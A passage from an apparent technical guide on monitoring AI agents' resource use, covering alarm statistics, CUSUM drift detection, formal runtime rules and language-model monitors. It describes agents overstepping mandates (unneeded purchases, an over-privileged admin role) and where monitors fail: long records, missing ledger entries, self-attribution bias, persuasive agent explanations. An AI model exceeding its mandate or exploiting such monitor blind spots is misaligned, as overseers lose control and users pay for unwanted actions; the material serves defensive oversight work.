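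The same could happen with the workshop. Suppose a predictor has learned that this agent buys an extra service every day or two, so it forecasts $300 of spending by day 10. If the agent spends $300, the forecast error is zero, even though the spending is $190 above the median of the past runs.

The operator can keep both a norm and a forecast. The norm should come from things the agent doesn't control, such as the mandate, current prices, and reviewed past runs. The forecast can then show early whether the run is about to leave the normal range. The TokenCast replay worked this way, with a fixed budget in place of the norm.

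The norm may have to change during a six-week run to account for new facts. A useful test is whether a new fact would still hold if another agent had the job. A price rise passes this test, as does the organizer's request for a payment page, but the seven accounts already open do not. A report from the agent that the free database is too small is harder to judge, since that could be a real obstacle or a poor excuse. The monitor would need evidence from the database provider before raising the norm.

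Estimates based on past runs can also come to include unnecessary purchases over time. If 15 of the 19 earlier agents had bought visitor statistics that nobody asked for, the purchase would count as normal. Keeping only successful runs would not fix this, because an agent can finish the job and still buy too much. Someone has to review at least a sample of the old ledgers and remove purchases the task didn't need.

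Regularly updating the baseline can also hide a gradual rise. If each new batch of runs uses 10% more than the last, and the operator compares it only with the last, every comparison shows a 10% increase, even though use more than doubles after eight updates. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, found a similar effect in simulated robots, where detectors treated drift below a certain rate as normal variation. Spending data may behave differently, but an operator can easily guard against this by keeping the first baseline and comparing every later one with it.

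A new model can shift the norm for good reasons. Its token use may differ greatly from the old model's, so the operator needs new runs to estimate it. But a new model doesn't change what a registration site needs, so if it opens twice as many accounts, the operator should find out why before accepting the higher number as normal.

Open-ended mandates are the hardest to estimate, because they may have no comparable runs. "Find more people for next year's workshop" could lead an agent to write ten emails or run an advertising campaign. The operator might split the work into familiar parts, such as a mailing and a web page, and use a baseline for each. Adding the baselines can overstate the need, because one account may serve several parts and because the agent may have chosen parts that the task didn't require.

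The agent can also propose a plan with amounts, which a person approves before any purchase. Unlike a per-step gate, this shows the person the whole expected footprint at once. When nobody knows how much the work should take, the range has to be wide, and the cap is the main protection. The ledger should record where each range came from, because a figure from 19 reviewed runs deserves more trust than one person's guess.

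## Setting alarm levels and testing them

The workshop agent's day-10 totals are higher than those of all 19 earlier agents, but in any group of 20 ordinary runs, one has to rank highest. The operator has to decide how unusual a run must be to trigger an alarm, which also determines how often ordinary runs will trigger one.

### From a rank to an alarm

One measure of how unusual a run is needs only its place among the past runs. For a counter such as spending, with n past runs at the same stage,

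p = (1 + number of past runs at least as high) / (n + 1).

Statisticians call this a conformal p-value, and *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) sets out its properties. None of the 19 earlier agents had spent $300 by day 10, so p = (1 + 0)/20 = 0.05. The counters for accounts, live keys and monthly commitments also give 0.05.

The formula assumes that the runs are exchangeable, so an ordinary new run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Such a run ranks highest among 20 runs one time in 20, whatever the distribution of spending, so an alarm at p ≤ 0.05 goes off in at most 5% of ordinary runs. The assumption fails if this workshop is much larger than the earlier ones, if hosting prices have risen, or if the operator has switched to a new model. The run may then rank highest for reasons unrelated to overreach.

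With 19 past runs, p can't go below 0.05, so an alarm set at 1% would never go off. A 1% alarm needs at least 99 past runs. The p-value also depends only on rank, so spending of $211 would have given the same 0.05 as $300 or $3,000. An operator with few past runs can add a fixed rule for extreme amounts, such as an alarm at five times the median.

The alarm is less sensitive when the earlier runs include overreach. If one of the 19 earlier agents had wasted money and reached $600, the present run would have p = 2/20 = 0.10 and would not trigger an alarm at the 5% level. Bates and colleagues assume that the reference data contain no such cases.

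The 5% rate is also only an average over the baselines an operator might collect. Suppose the operator keeps these 19 runs and raises an alarm whenever a later run exceeds the highest of them. There is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that all 19 came from the 90% of ordinary runs with the smallest footprints. If so, more than 10% of later ordinary runs will set off the alarm. About one operator in seven would therefore get more than twice the planned rate of false alarms until the baseline changed.

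More past runs reduce this risk. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, give the minimum number for an operator who wants to be confident about a particular baseline. If α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it, n must satisfy

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ.

An operator needs 59 past runs to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%, and 299 to be equally confident that it is no higher than 1%.

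### Several counters at once

The workshop monitor has four counters. If they were independent and each had a 5% alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in an ordinary run would be

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the alarm level by the number of counters. Each counter then gets 1.25%, which keeps the overall rate at or below 5% even if the counters are related. But a 1.25% alarm needs at least 79 past runs, so with the workshop's 19 it could never go off. The correction also makes real overreach harder to detect, particularly when it affects only one counter.

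Footprint counters are rarely independent. Opening an account often means creating a key and a subscription too, so an ordinary run that is high on one counter tends to be high on the others. *Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2023) uses this overlap to make the correction for testing several counters less severe. The method ranks the runs on each counter, keeps only each run's highest rank, and sets the alarm from those ranks. The paper proves that this never does worse than Bonferroni, and it does better when the counters rise and fall together.

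The workshop operator can apply the same idea by ranking all 20 runs, including the present one, on each counter. The present run ranks 20th out of 20 on every counter, so no other run reaches rank 20 on any of them. The combined p-value is 1/20 = 0.05, compared with 0.20 under Bonferroni. If the present run had ranked 20th only on spending, and three different past runs had ranked 20th on the other counters, four runs would share the highest rank and the combined p-value would be 4/20 = 0.20, the same as under Bonferroni.

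### Checking every day

A monitor that runs daily during a six-week mandate has 42 chances to raise a false alarm. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a treatment repeatedly as results come in. According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a useless treatment has an 8% chance of passing a test at the 5% significance level at least once if it is tested twice, 14% if tested five times, 25% if tested 20 times and 32% if tested 50 times. A false positive becomes certain with unlimited tests, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*.

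If an agent's spending behaved like trial data, 42 daily checks would give a false alarm in 25% to 32% of ordinary runs. This is lower than the 88% expected from independent checks because each day's total includes all spending from earlier days.

Sadhuka and colleagues avoid the extra false alarms from repeated checks by comparing the current run with the most extreme moment of each past run. For spending, the operator can divide each past run's cumulative total on each day by the usual total for that day, then keep the run's highest ratio. Each day, the monitor compares the new run's ratio with those highs. Because each high reflects the run's most extreme day, the false-alarm rate covers all 42 checks.

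On day 10, the workshop agent has spent 2.7 times the median of $110, and the highest past run had spent 1.9 times the median. Suppose another earlier agent bought nearly everything on day 2, when it had spent $100 and the median was $40. Its ratio was 2.5, so a new run would have to exceed 2.5 instead of 1.9 to set off the alarm. The present run still does, but if it had spent $250, it would not have set off the alarm despite being above every past run on day 10. The operator should also calculate the usual totals from a separate group of past runs. Sadhuka and colleagues divide their data this way, but this is hard to do with only 19 runs.

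This method limits false alarms whatever the monitor measures, but a poor measure will miss most bad runs. Sadhuka and colleagues tested it on agents answering questions, with another model scoring each step. At an allowed false-alarm rate of 40%, the raw scores caught 36% of failing runs and wrongly flagged 12% of good ones. Their own system, e-valuator, which compares the sequence of scores with past successes and failures, caught 78% and wrongly flagged 31%.

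*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for simple methods. On maths problems and harmful conversations, a single well-chosen threshold was competitive with e-valuator and raised its alarms earlier. The threshold worked much better with scores from a dedicated checking model than with the agent model's own confidence. Neither study measured resource use, but a single threshold seems a sensible start for a footprint monitor, since e-valuator also needs examples of bad runs to learn from.

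Another approach treats monitoring as a series of bets. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces LeBet, a system that learns warning signs from past runs. One possible sign is a repeated action whose tool call fails. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1. At each step, it multiplies the score by a number above 1 if the sign appears and below 1 if it doesn't.

Suppose the sign appears in at most 10% of the steps of an ordinary run, whatever came before. The monitor could multiply the score by 3.08 when the sign appears and by 0.77 when it doesn't. In an ordinary run, the average multiplier is then at most

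0.1 × 3.08 + 0.9 × 0.77 = 1.

The score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where someone starting with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. An alarm set at a score of 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however often the monitor checks. A new agent stuck on its first call would reach a score of 0.77 × 3.08³ = 22 on the fourth attempt. The looping accounting agent would have triggered the alarm in about a second.

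The weakness is that good behaviour lowers the score. After 20 uneventful steps the score is about 0.005, and the agent then needs eight failed repeats in a row to set off the alarm. On a long task, an agent that behaved well for a month could overreach for some time before the score rose enough to set off the alarm.

### Slow drift

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the score fall below a fixed floor. It also detects small, persistent increases that no single day would reveal. Let xᵢ be the amount used on day i, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of ordinary daily use. The test first converts each amount to standard units,

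yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/σ,

and then updates a running sum that starts at zero:

Wᵢ = max(0, Wᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k).

The constant k is an allowance for normal variation, and an alarm goes off when W passes a set level, often 5.

The usual choice for k is half the increase that the operator wants to detect. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, derives this from a test that compares two explanations of the data. If the mean has risen by d standard deviations and the data follow a normal curve, the logarithm of how much more likely the value yᵢ has become is

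d × (yᵢ − d/2).

A value is evidence for the rise if it is above d/2 and against it if it is below. The right k for detecting a rise of one standard deviation is therefore 0.5.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with 15 values. The first seven follow the ordinary pattern, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and then the mean rises by about 6.5. In the table, these values represent an agent's daily computing costs in dollars.

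| Day | Cost | Standard units (y) | Running sum (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $52.49 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | $59.76 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | $59.46 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | $59.30 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | $55.68 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | $57.16 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

On day 8, for example, the sum is 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59. It passes 5 on day 12, five days into the increase, by which time the agent has spent about $41 more than usual. A common rule for single values, which raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the mean, would have missed the increase because none of the 15 days cost more than $65.

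Tables from SAS, a statistical software company, give the average number of checks before an alarm. With k = 0.5 and an alarm level of 5, a CUSUM for increases only raises a false alarm every 931 checks and detects a rise of one standard deviation after 10.4. Lowering the level to 4 cuts the detection time to 8.4 checks but raises the false alarm rate to one in 335. Even at a level of 5, an operator who checks 1,000 agents a day would get about one false alarm daily.

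The three-standard-deviation rule detects large, sudden jumps faster than a CUSUM does, but it is much slower to detect small rises. In the textbook's comparison, the rule takes an average of 1.2 checks to detect a rise of four standard deviations, and a CUSUM takes 2.0. For a rise of one standard deviation, the rule takes 44 checks and a CUSUM takes 10.4. According to the textbook, people often run both, and a footprint monitor could do the same.

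These figures assume that daily values are independent and follow a normal curve. Server costs may roughly fit that assumption, but purchases don't if the agent buys most of its services in the first week. For purchases, the operator could subtract the usual amount for each day before adding up the values, then measure the false-alarm rate on past runs instead of relying on the tables.

Like the norm, the ordinary mean has to come from outside the run. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the danger of taking it from the run itself when testing for declining performance in long conversations. In one replay of recorded sessions, the best detector caught only 6.7% of the changes because the decline had started on the first turn and was included in the baseline.

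A CUSUM alarm does not identify the cause of the rise. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in users' requests, the model, its tools and its safety rules as possible causes of drift in a deployed system. The agent would cause only some of these changes.

### Why most alarms may be false

When overreach is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it classifies most runs correctly. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs involve overreach, and the monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These error rates are close to those of the Cumulative Consent Ledger. The monitor raises 10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms and 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 false ones, so about 15% of its alarms are true.

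In general, if b is the share of runs with overreach, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

Better detection hardly helps. Catching all 10 cases would raise the share from 15% to 17%. Reducing false alarms helps much more, provided that detection stays at 90%:

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
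|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1.0 | 90% |

In practice, a stricter alarm usually misses more. A rank-based alarm at 0.1% would also need 999 past runs.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for intruders in computer logs. Axelsson's example is a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. If a detector caught every intruder record but raised one false alarm per 100,000 ordinary records, only two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would stop responding to them.

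Axelsson's detector has to be so accurate because it classifies single records. A footprint monitor that classified every step would have the same problem. If each of the 1,000 runs had 40 steps, a 5% false-alarm rate per step would produce about 2,000 false alarms, compared with about 50 at the same rate per run.

The result also depends heavily on how common overreach is, which few operators know. If 100 of the 1,000 runs involved overreach, the same monitor would raise 90 true alarms and 45 false ones. Chen and colleagues tested LeBet on a small coding model that failed more than 80% of its tasks. LeBet wrongly stopped 13.64% of the runs that would have succeeded, and the published figures imply that it caught only about 30% of the failing ones. Yet about nine in ten of its alarms were right because most runs failed.

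Acting on every alarm wastes a lot of effort when most are false, but ignoring them makes the monitor useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma and examines policies that include a waiting time. A second check can also help. If it has the same error rates as the first and is independent of it, about 8 true alarms and 2.5 false ones remain out of the original 58 or 59. Checking whether the registration site actually uses the support chat might achieve this, but testing the same total again the next day would not, because most of the evidence would be the same.

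### Weighing harm and reversibility

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth raising. Let q be the chance that the run involves overreach, L the loss that acting now would prevent if it does, and c the cost of checking. The alarm is worth raising if

qL > c.

If a check costs $10 and the chance of overreach is 15%, the check is worthwhile only when the loss L is more than about $65, so a single $60 renewal falls just short. A key that could expose 200 people's personal data is worth checking even when overreach is unlikely, because at a loss of $5,000, a 0.2% chance is enough to justify the $10.

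Reversibility matters because L includes only what acting now can still save. If an agent starts a server that costs $2 an hour, a one-hour delay in the alarm adds $2 to the bill. If the agent sends money to a stranger, an alarm one minute later may be too late to recover any of it. Alarms for reversible costs can therefore wait for stronger evidence, while alarms for irreversible costs have to come before the action.

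This is a reason to give the counters different alarm levels. The overall false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% as long as the levels add up to no more than 5%. The operator could allow 2% for live keys, where the possible harm is greatest, and 1% for each of the other three. These levels would need 49 past runs for keys and 99 for the rest. The same reasoning applies to a CUSUM, and SAS describes a method for choosing k and the alarm level to minimize the long-run cost of the whole scheme.

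For severe harms, an operator may prefer to set the share of overreach cases the monitor can miss and accept the resulting false-alarm rate. Schirmer et al. and Sadhuka et al. both note that their methods can also be used this way. Calibration then requires examples of overreach instead of ordinary runs. Most operators have few real examples and would have to create them.

Some alarms, such as the one for a projected total above the cap, need no baseline at all.

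### Testing the monitor

An alarm level meant to give 5% false alarms may not do so in practice, just as TokenCast's initial 90% intervals contained only 82% of outcomes. Before relying on the monitor, the operator should freeze its settings and test it on runs that weren't used to choose them. The test needs ordinary runs and four kinds of difficult case.

The operator can measure detection with *planted overreach*, either by adding unneeded purchases, accounts or keys to copies of ordinary ledgers or by instructing an agent to overreach in a simulated environment. The cases should vary in size and speed, from one $200 purchase to an extra $5 a day, because a monitor that catches the first may miss the second. Edited ledgers are easy to make, but they don't show how an agent would behave if it were trying to avoid the monitor.

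*Legitimate but unusually large tasks* test whether the monitor distinguishes necessary use from excess. A site for a 2,000-person conference might properly use several times the resources that the workshop site should. If the alarm levels are based only on past workshops, the monitor will flag the conference every time.

*Missing records* can make a large footprint look normal. If the workshop ledger were missing the helper agent's three purchases, it would show $170 in charges, four accounts, three live keys and $105 in monthly commitments. All four are within the range of the 19 past runs, and the projected total would fall to $275, so every alarm would stop. A good monitor should report when its data are incomplete.

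Alarm settings that work for one agent model may not work after an upgrade. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tuned its drift detectors on GPT-4o-mini and then applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM detected the planned drift in only 6 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A threshold rule detected it in 11 conversations with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also went off in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations that had no drift. These tests measured the quality of conversations, not spending, but they are a good reason to repeat the whole alarm test when the agent's model changes.

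Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 planted cases, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If it raises no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%.

The most important test results are how much the agent wasted before the alarm, what unneeded access it held in the meantime, and how many false alarms the monitor raised per 1,000 ordinary runs. Schirmer and colleagues measure delay only for the cases that a monitor catches, which can make a monitor that catches a few easy cases quickly look better than it is. A missed case should therefore count at its full loss.

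The third is how much legitimate work the monitor stopped. Sadhuka and colleagues' system used 16% fewer tokens on a set of maths problems by ending runs that seemed likely to fail. But the share of problems solved fell from 57% to 49%, because some of those runs would have succeeded.

The operator should try a per-step gate and a plain cap on the same runs, since both are simpler to build. For the workshop, suppose a later review finds that the site needed everything except the visitor statistics and the support chat. Suppose also that the organizer cancels both as soon as an alarm goes off.

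| Check | First response | Spent on unneeded services | Effect on needed services |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 per-step gate | None | $200 | None, but the total reaches $535 |
| $400 cap on charges | Day 35 | $100 | The database's renewal fails |
| Projected total compared with the cap | Day 8 | $40 | None |
| Comparison with past runs on day 10 | Day 10 | $100 | The remaining renewals would exceed the cap by $35 |

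The cap limits the waste, but it blocks whichever charge comes next, which on day 35 is the database. The alarm on day 8 comes before the agent buys the support chat, when the needed services still fit within the budget at $375. By day 10, the agent has already spent $60 on the chat, so the organizer has to find another $35 or give something up.

One case isn't enough to rank these checks in general. The test should also include single harmful acts, such as a $5,000 payment to a stranger, which the gate is better able to stop.

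## Choosing rules, a language model or a person to judge the record

On day 8 the workshop's projected total passes $400, and on day 9 the helper agent buys support chat. A program can detect both from the ledger, but it can't determine whether a registration site for 200 people needs support chat. A language model can make a reasonable guess at that, but only the organizer knows whether they would pay for it anyway.

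Code should add up the agent's resource use and compare the totals with the limits. A language model can judge whether an unusual purchase serves the agent's assigned task, and a person should decide any cases that remain unclear.

| Question about the workshop | Who should answer it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Is the projected total above $400? | Code | It is arithmetic on the ledger |
| Has the agent paid for the same service twice? | Code | It is a search for matching entries |
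| Does registration need visitor statistics? | A language model | It depends on what the mandate means |
| Is support chat worth $120 over six weeks? | The organizer | Neither the mandate nor the ledger contains the answer |

### Why code should do the counting

Language models often miscount when they read long records. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on 174 long lists of records. For each list, the model had to choose between two answers based on a count, such as whether more than 100 users had reported an error. When the models read the lists directly, Qwen 3.6 chose correctly 28.7% of the time and Gemma 4 did so 43.1% of the time.

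Those scores count 80 lists as failures because they exceeded the input limit. On the 94 that fit, the models scored 57.4% and 79.8% with the best prompting method for each, compared with about 50% for guessing. But when the models wrote a program to do the counting, they got every task right in a larger set of 1,200. Given the exact count, they made the right choice 93.0% and 100.0% of the time.

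Both are fairly small models, but *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading models of that time also struggled to count and combine facts across moderately long inputs. A newer model may do better, though there is little reason to rely on one for a sum that a few lines of code can compute exactly.

Song and colleagues also gave the models false counts that reversed the correct answer, and the models followed them in 92.8% and 100.0% of cases. An error in the ledger is therefore likely to carry over into the model's verdict, so the operator has to check the totals separately.

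### A spending rule in formal runtime verification

Formal runtime verification checks a stream of events against a rule written in a language with an exact mathematical meaning. Software first turns each action into a timestamped event in a standard format, such as "charge 31, $60, day 9". As events arrive, the monitor updates its answer about whether the rule has been broken, and the same events always produce the same answer.

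MonPoly, an established tool for this, uses metric first-order temporal logic. "Temporal" means that a rule can refer to earlier events, and "metric" means that it can specify how long ago they happened. "First-order" means that one rule can cover every mandate or payee without naming each. According to *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017), the language can also compute sums and averages. One example rule limits how many times in 31 days a user can withdraw at least twice their average amount.

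Suppose the workshop operator wants this rule: charges on one mandate may not exceed $200 in any seven days, unless the organizer approved more today or yesterday. In slightly simplified notation, the monitor raises an alarm when

(s ← SUM x; m ONCE[0,6] charge(m, i, x)) AND s > 200 AND NOT ONCE[0,1] approval(m).

Here charge(m, i, x) is charge number i, for x dollars, on mandate m. ONCE[0,6] selects events from today and the previous six days, and SUM totals their amounts for each mandate. The charge number keeps two charges of the same amount from counting as one. The last part checks for an approval for that mandate from today or yesterday.

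| Day | New charge | Total for the last seven days | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $45 | $150 | No |
| 6 | $40 | $190 | No |
| 8 | $50 | $200 | No |
| 9 | $60 | $225 | Yes |

An approval on day 8 would have prevented the alarm, but one on day 7 would have been too old. The rule also needs a limit on the whole trajectory, as a daily limit does, because an agent that spent $28 every day would never break the rule but would spend $1,176 in six weeks.

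Each event in the record must match the rule's definition of it. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, separates attempts from completed effects. If a gate refuses a $90 purchase, the attempt belongs in the record, but the $90 doesn't belong in the total. Ferrando also points out that an agent saying something is approved is not evidence that it is. The approval event in the spending rule should therefore come from the organizer's own account.

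### How formal rules perform on agent records

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran MonPoly and similar checks on recorded agent runs. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: destroying something, removing a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings.

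The rules flagged 347 of 483 recorded attacks (71.8%) in STAC, where harmless-looking steps lead up to a harmful one. Two other checking programs, one with a machine-checked proof that its method is correct, flagged the same 347. In AgentDojo, which tests agents with planted malicious instructions, the rules flagged 70.1% of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). On banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because legitimate banking tasks also involve sending payments.

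Most of these false alarms come from gaps in the records. No AgentDojo run contains an approval, because the user sends only one message, at the start. A rule against unapproved payments therefore flags every payment, as a simple keyword search would.

Precision improved when the records contained useful history. Kekatos and colleagues changed the payment rule to flag only payees who had not appeared in earlier account data. The rule flagged 6 of 25 harmless banking runs instead of 11, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. They recommend treating a payee as known only if the name came back from an account lookup that the agent made. This stricter condition did not change the false-alarm rate or the detection rate.

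The results give little evidence of how well a seven-day spending rule would work. None of the recorded collections includes the time of each event, so Kekatos and colleagues could test time limits only on logs they wrote themselves. They propose twelve fields for future records, including the time, the session and an approval number. The workshop ledger records the time but would also need the approval number.

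Rules about types of action also miss harm that depends on meaning. On R-Judge, whose unsafe cases include privacy leaks and bad advice, the five rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones.

### What a language model can judge

A language model can compare an action with the purpose of a request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control. A second model, which reviews the agent's actions before they run, detected the mismatch. A fixed rule could have caught this only if someone had specified in advance which roles suit which requests.

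Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version of this reviewer. A fast first check blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. A slower check with written reasoning reconsidered the blocked actions and reduced false alarms to 0.4%. But the two checks together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the first check alone. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be quite different.

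In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly decided the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A footprint monitor could make the same mistake if it treated "get the site ready" as consent to every subscription that might improve the site.

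### Language models on long records

A six-week mandate produces a long record, and some monitors do badly on long records. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) started with an agent that reads a user's email to find out what she owes her friends and then pays them. They added unrelated email and file searches until the longest records exceeded 50,000 tokens. Each malicious record contained a violation, such as a payment to the wrong person, and had a benign twin that was otherwise identical. Seven Claude models, all now superseded, scored the records for suspicion from 1 to 5.

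The measure was the suspicion gap,

Δ = average score of malicious records − average score of benign records.

When records exceeded 30,000 tokens, standard monitors scored benign ones higher than malicious ones. Changing the alarm threshold can't fix that, because the scores are in the wrong order. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a similar decline on a different task, which is to identify the step that caused an agent to fail. Existing methods found that step in 35% to 50% of short trajectories but fewer than 15% of long ones.

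To address this, Yang and colleagues had one model extract the relevant facts into a short ledger and another judge only the ledger. The gap then rose above 1.5 for most kinds of violation, even in the longest records. The weakest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gained little on the more complex cases.

The comparison is biased toward the ledgers, though, because the extracting model was told which kind of fact to look for, while the standard monitor was told only to look for suspicious behaviour in general. All the records also came from one task.

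Some monitors gave no verdict. When the agent had split a large payment into smaller ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 did not judge any record under 40,000 tokens and refused to judge at least 80% of the longer ones. It apparently misclassified the question as a request for help with money laundering. Asking for a neutral list of facts avoided the refusals, but the second model then sometimes failed to identify why the payments mattered. An operator should record a refusal as "not judged", because treating it as a pass would hide the cases that most need attention.

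### Short ledgers written by a model

*Write Once, Check Many* provides a fairer test, because the model that writes the ledger is not given the rule. It reads each trajectory once and describes every action, with its recipient, amount and result, in about 1,100 tokens. A reader model then checks one rule at a time against this ledger, without access to the trajectory. The writer and reader are the same 12-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

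The test used 900 trajectories and eight sets of rules. Each score below is the chance that the monitor rates a trajectory that breaks a rule as more suspicious than one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. SHADE-Arena contains office and personal tasks, some with a hidden harmful side task, and τ-bench contains customer service tasks for an airline and a shop.

| Rules | 12B model, short ledger | 12B model, full record | 31B model, full record |
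|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, single actions | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.923 |
| SHADE-Arena, several facts combined | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.713 |
| τ-bench, single actions | 0.938 | 0.830 | 0.929 |
| τ-bench, counts and totals | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.905 |

On all eight sets, the 12B model did at least as well with short ledgers as with full records, and on four it did clearly better. For eight separate checks of a SHADE-Arena trajectory, the ledger method used 45,000 to 50,000 tokens, including those used to write the ledger, while rereading used 240,000. For a single check, the ledger method used slightly more tokens than rereading.

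Part of the ledger's benefit may come from picking out the relevant actions first. When the 12B model listed those actions before judging the full record, it was no longer clearly at a disadvantage. But it had to read about 30,000 tokens per check, compared with 2,100 for a ledger.

The last row of the table, which matters most for footprints, covers one rule about changing two or more orders and another about charging or refunding more than $100 in total. The 31B model reading full records did clearly better on these rules than the 12B model with a ledger. The larger model's advantage probably comes from its size, because the 12B model scored almost the same with full records as with a ledger. But neither model was necessary, since the researchers had used a script to work out the correct answers from the tool results.

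Model-written ledgers can also lose the figures a footprint monitor needs. A format with fixed sections reduced ten purchases to one line without the amount. The prose format kept the recipient, amount or file with its action for 71% of 611 actions, compared with 30% for the fixed sections. This is another reason to take charges and holdings from providers' records and use a model-written description only for what the user asked for and what the agent did.

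The short ledgers did worse than full records when the evidence was in long command outputs (0.770 against 0.896) or message contents. Any fact the writer leaves out of a ledger is missing from every later check of it, so the operator should also keep the full trajectory.

### Asking a specific question

A monitor may have all the evidence and still not use it. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested nine models by showing them an assistant's reply and asking whether the reply leaked another customer's data. In the easiest version, a leaked value was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program got every case right, but the models averaged 60.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

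In a follow-up, Xu told the models to check whether the value was the right kind for its field, and their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. In another test, six models averaged 68.2% when given only the customer's true stored value and 100% when also given an explicit rule for comparing it with the reply. The models were not the newest even at the time, and leaked data is a different problem from excess spending. Still, the results are a good reason not to ask a monitor simply whether a record looks suspicious.

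For the support chat, the operator could give the model the organizer's original request, the ledger entry and the range from earlier events, then ask which words in the request call for this service and whether people could register without it. If the model can't find any such words, that result is more useful than a suspicion score of 4.

### What makes a monitor trusted

A trusted monitor needs to be independent of the agent, use inputs the agent can't write, and be competent enough to make the judgement. Plain code easily meets the first condition, but it can't judge whether a purchase makes sense. All three conditions take more care to meet with a language model.

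Asking the agent to judge its own action in the same conversation is the least independent arrangement. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that they tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed planted malicious instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 in the original one.

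The bias was strongest when models judged actions they had just produced. Khullar and colleagues therefore warn that testing a model on other people's examples can make self-monitoring look better than it is. More reasoning did not reliably remove the bias. Telling a model that it had written the action did not cause it, so judging the action in a new conversation is an easy and useful precaution.

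A new conversation doesn't change the model's assumptions, however. Like a reference agent, a monitor that runs on the agent's own model may accept an unneeded purchase for the same bad reason the agent made it. Even different models can share assumptions. In an early version of Xu's test, two leading models approved all 40 topics as sound, but a simple statistical check then found a bias that invalidated three of the study's findings. A norm based on reviewed past runs gives the monitor a basis for comparison beyond its own judgment.

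The monitor's inputs matter because an agent can write a persuasive explanation for almost any purchase. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. It was worse at catching agents that had gone too far when it also saw the explanations and results. It had the lowest miss rate when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

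One drawback of this design is that when an explanation is true, the monitor has to get the facts from another source, such as the database provider.

The main agent's instructions appear in a helper agent's conversation as a user's request, so a monitor that sees only that conversation will classify every purchase there as authorized. Anthropic checks delegated work both when an agent hands it over and when the results come back. For the workshop, the monitor should compare the helper's support chat with the organizer's mandate, regardless of what the main agent told the helper to buy.

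Models vary widely in how well they monitor. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which mostly tested inexpensive models, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Some models with few false alarms may flag very little, so an operator has to look at both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

The most capable model available may also be the one that runs the agent, so choosing the most competent monitor can mean giving up some independence. An operator can use that model in a new conversation alongside a weaker one from another developer, and send the cases on which they disagree to a person. Since performance on long records differs so much between models, the operator should test each monitor on records as long as the ones it will judge.

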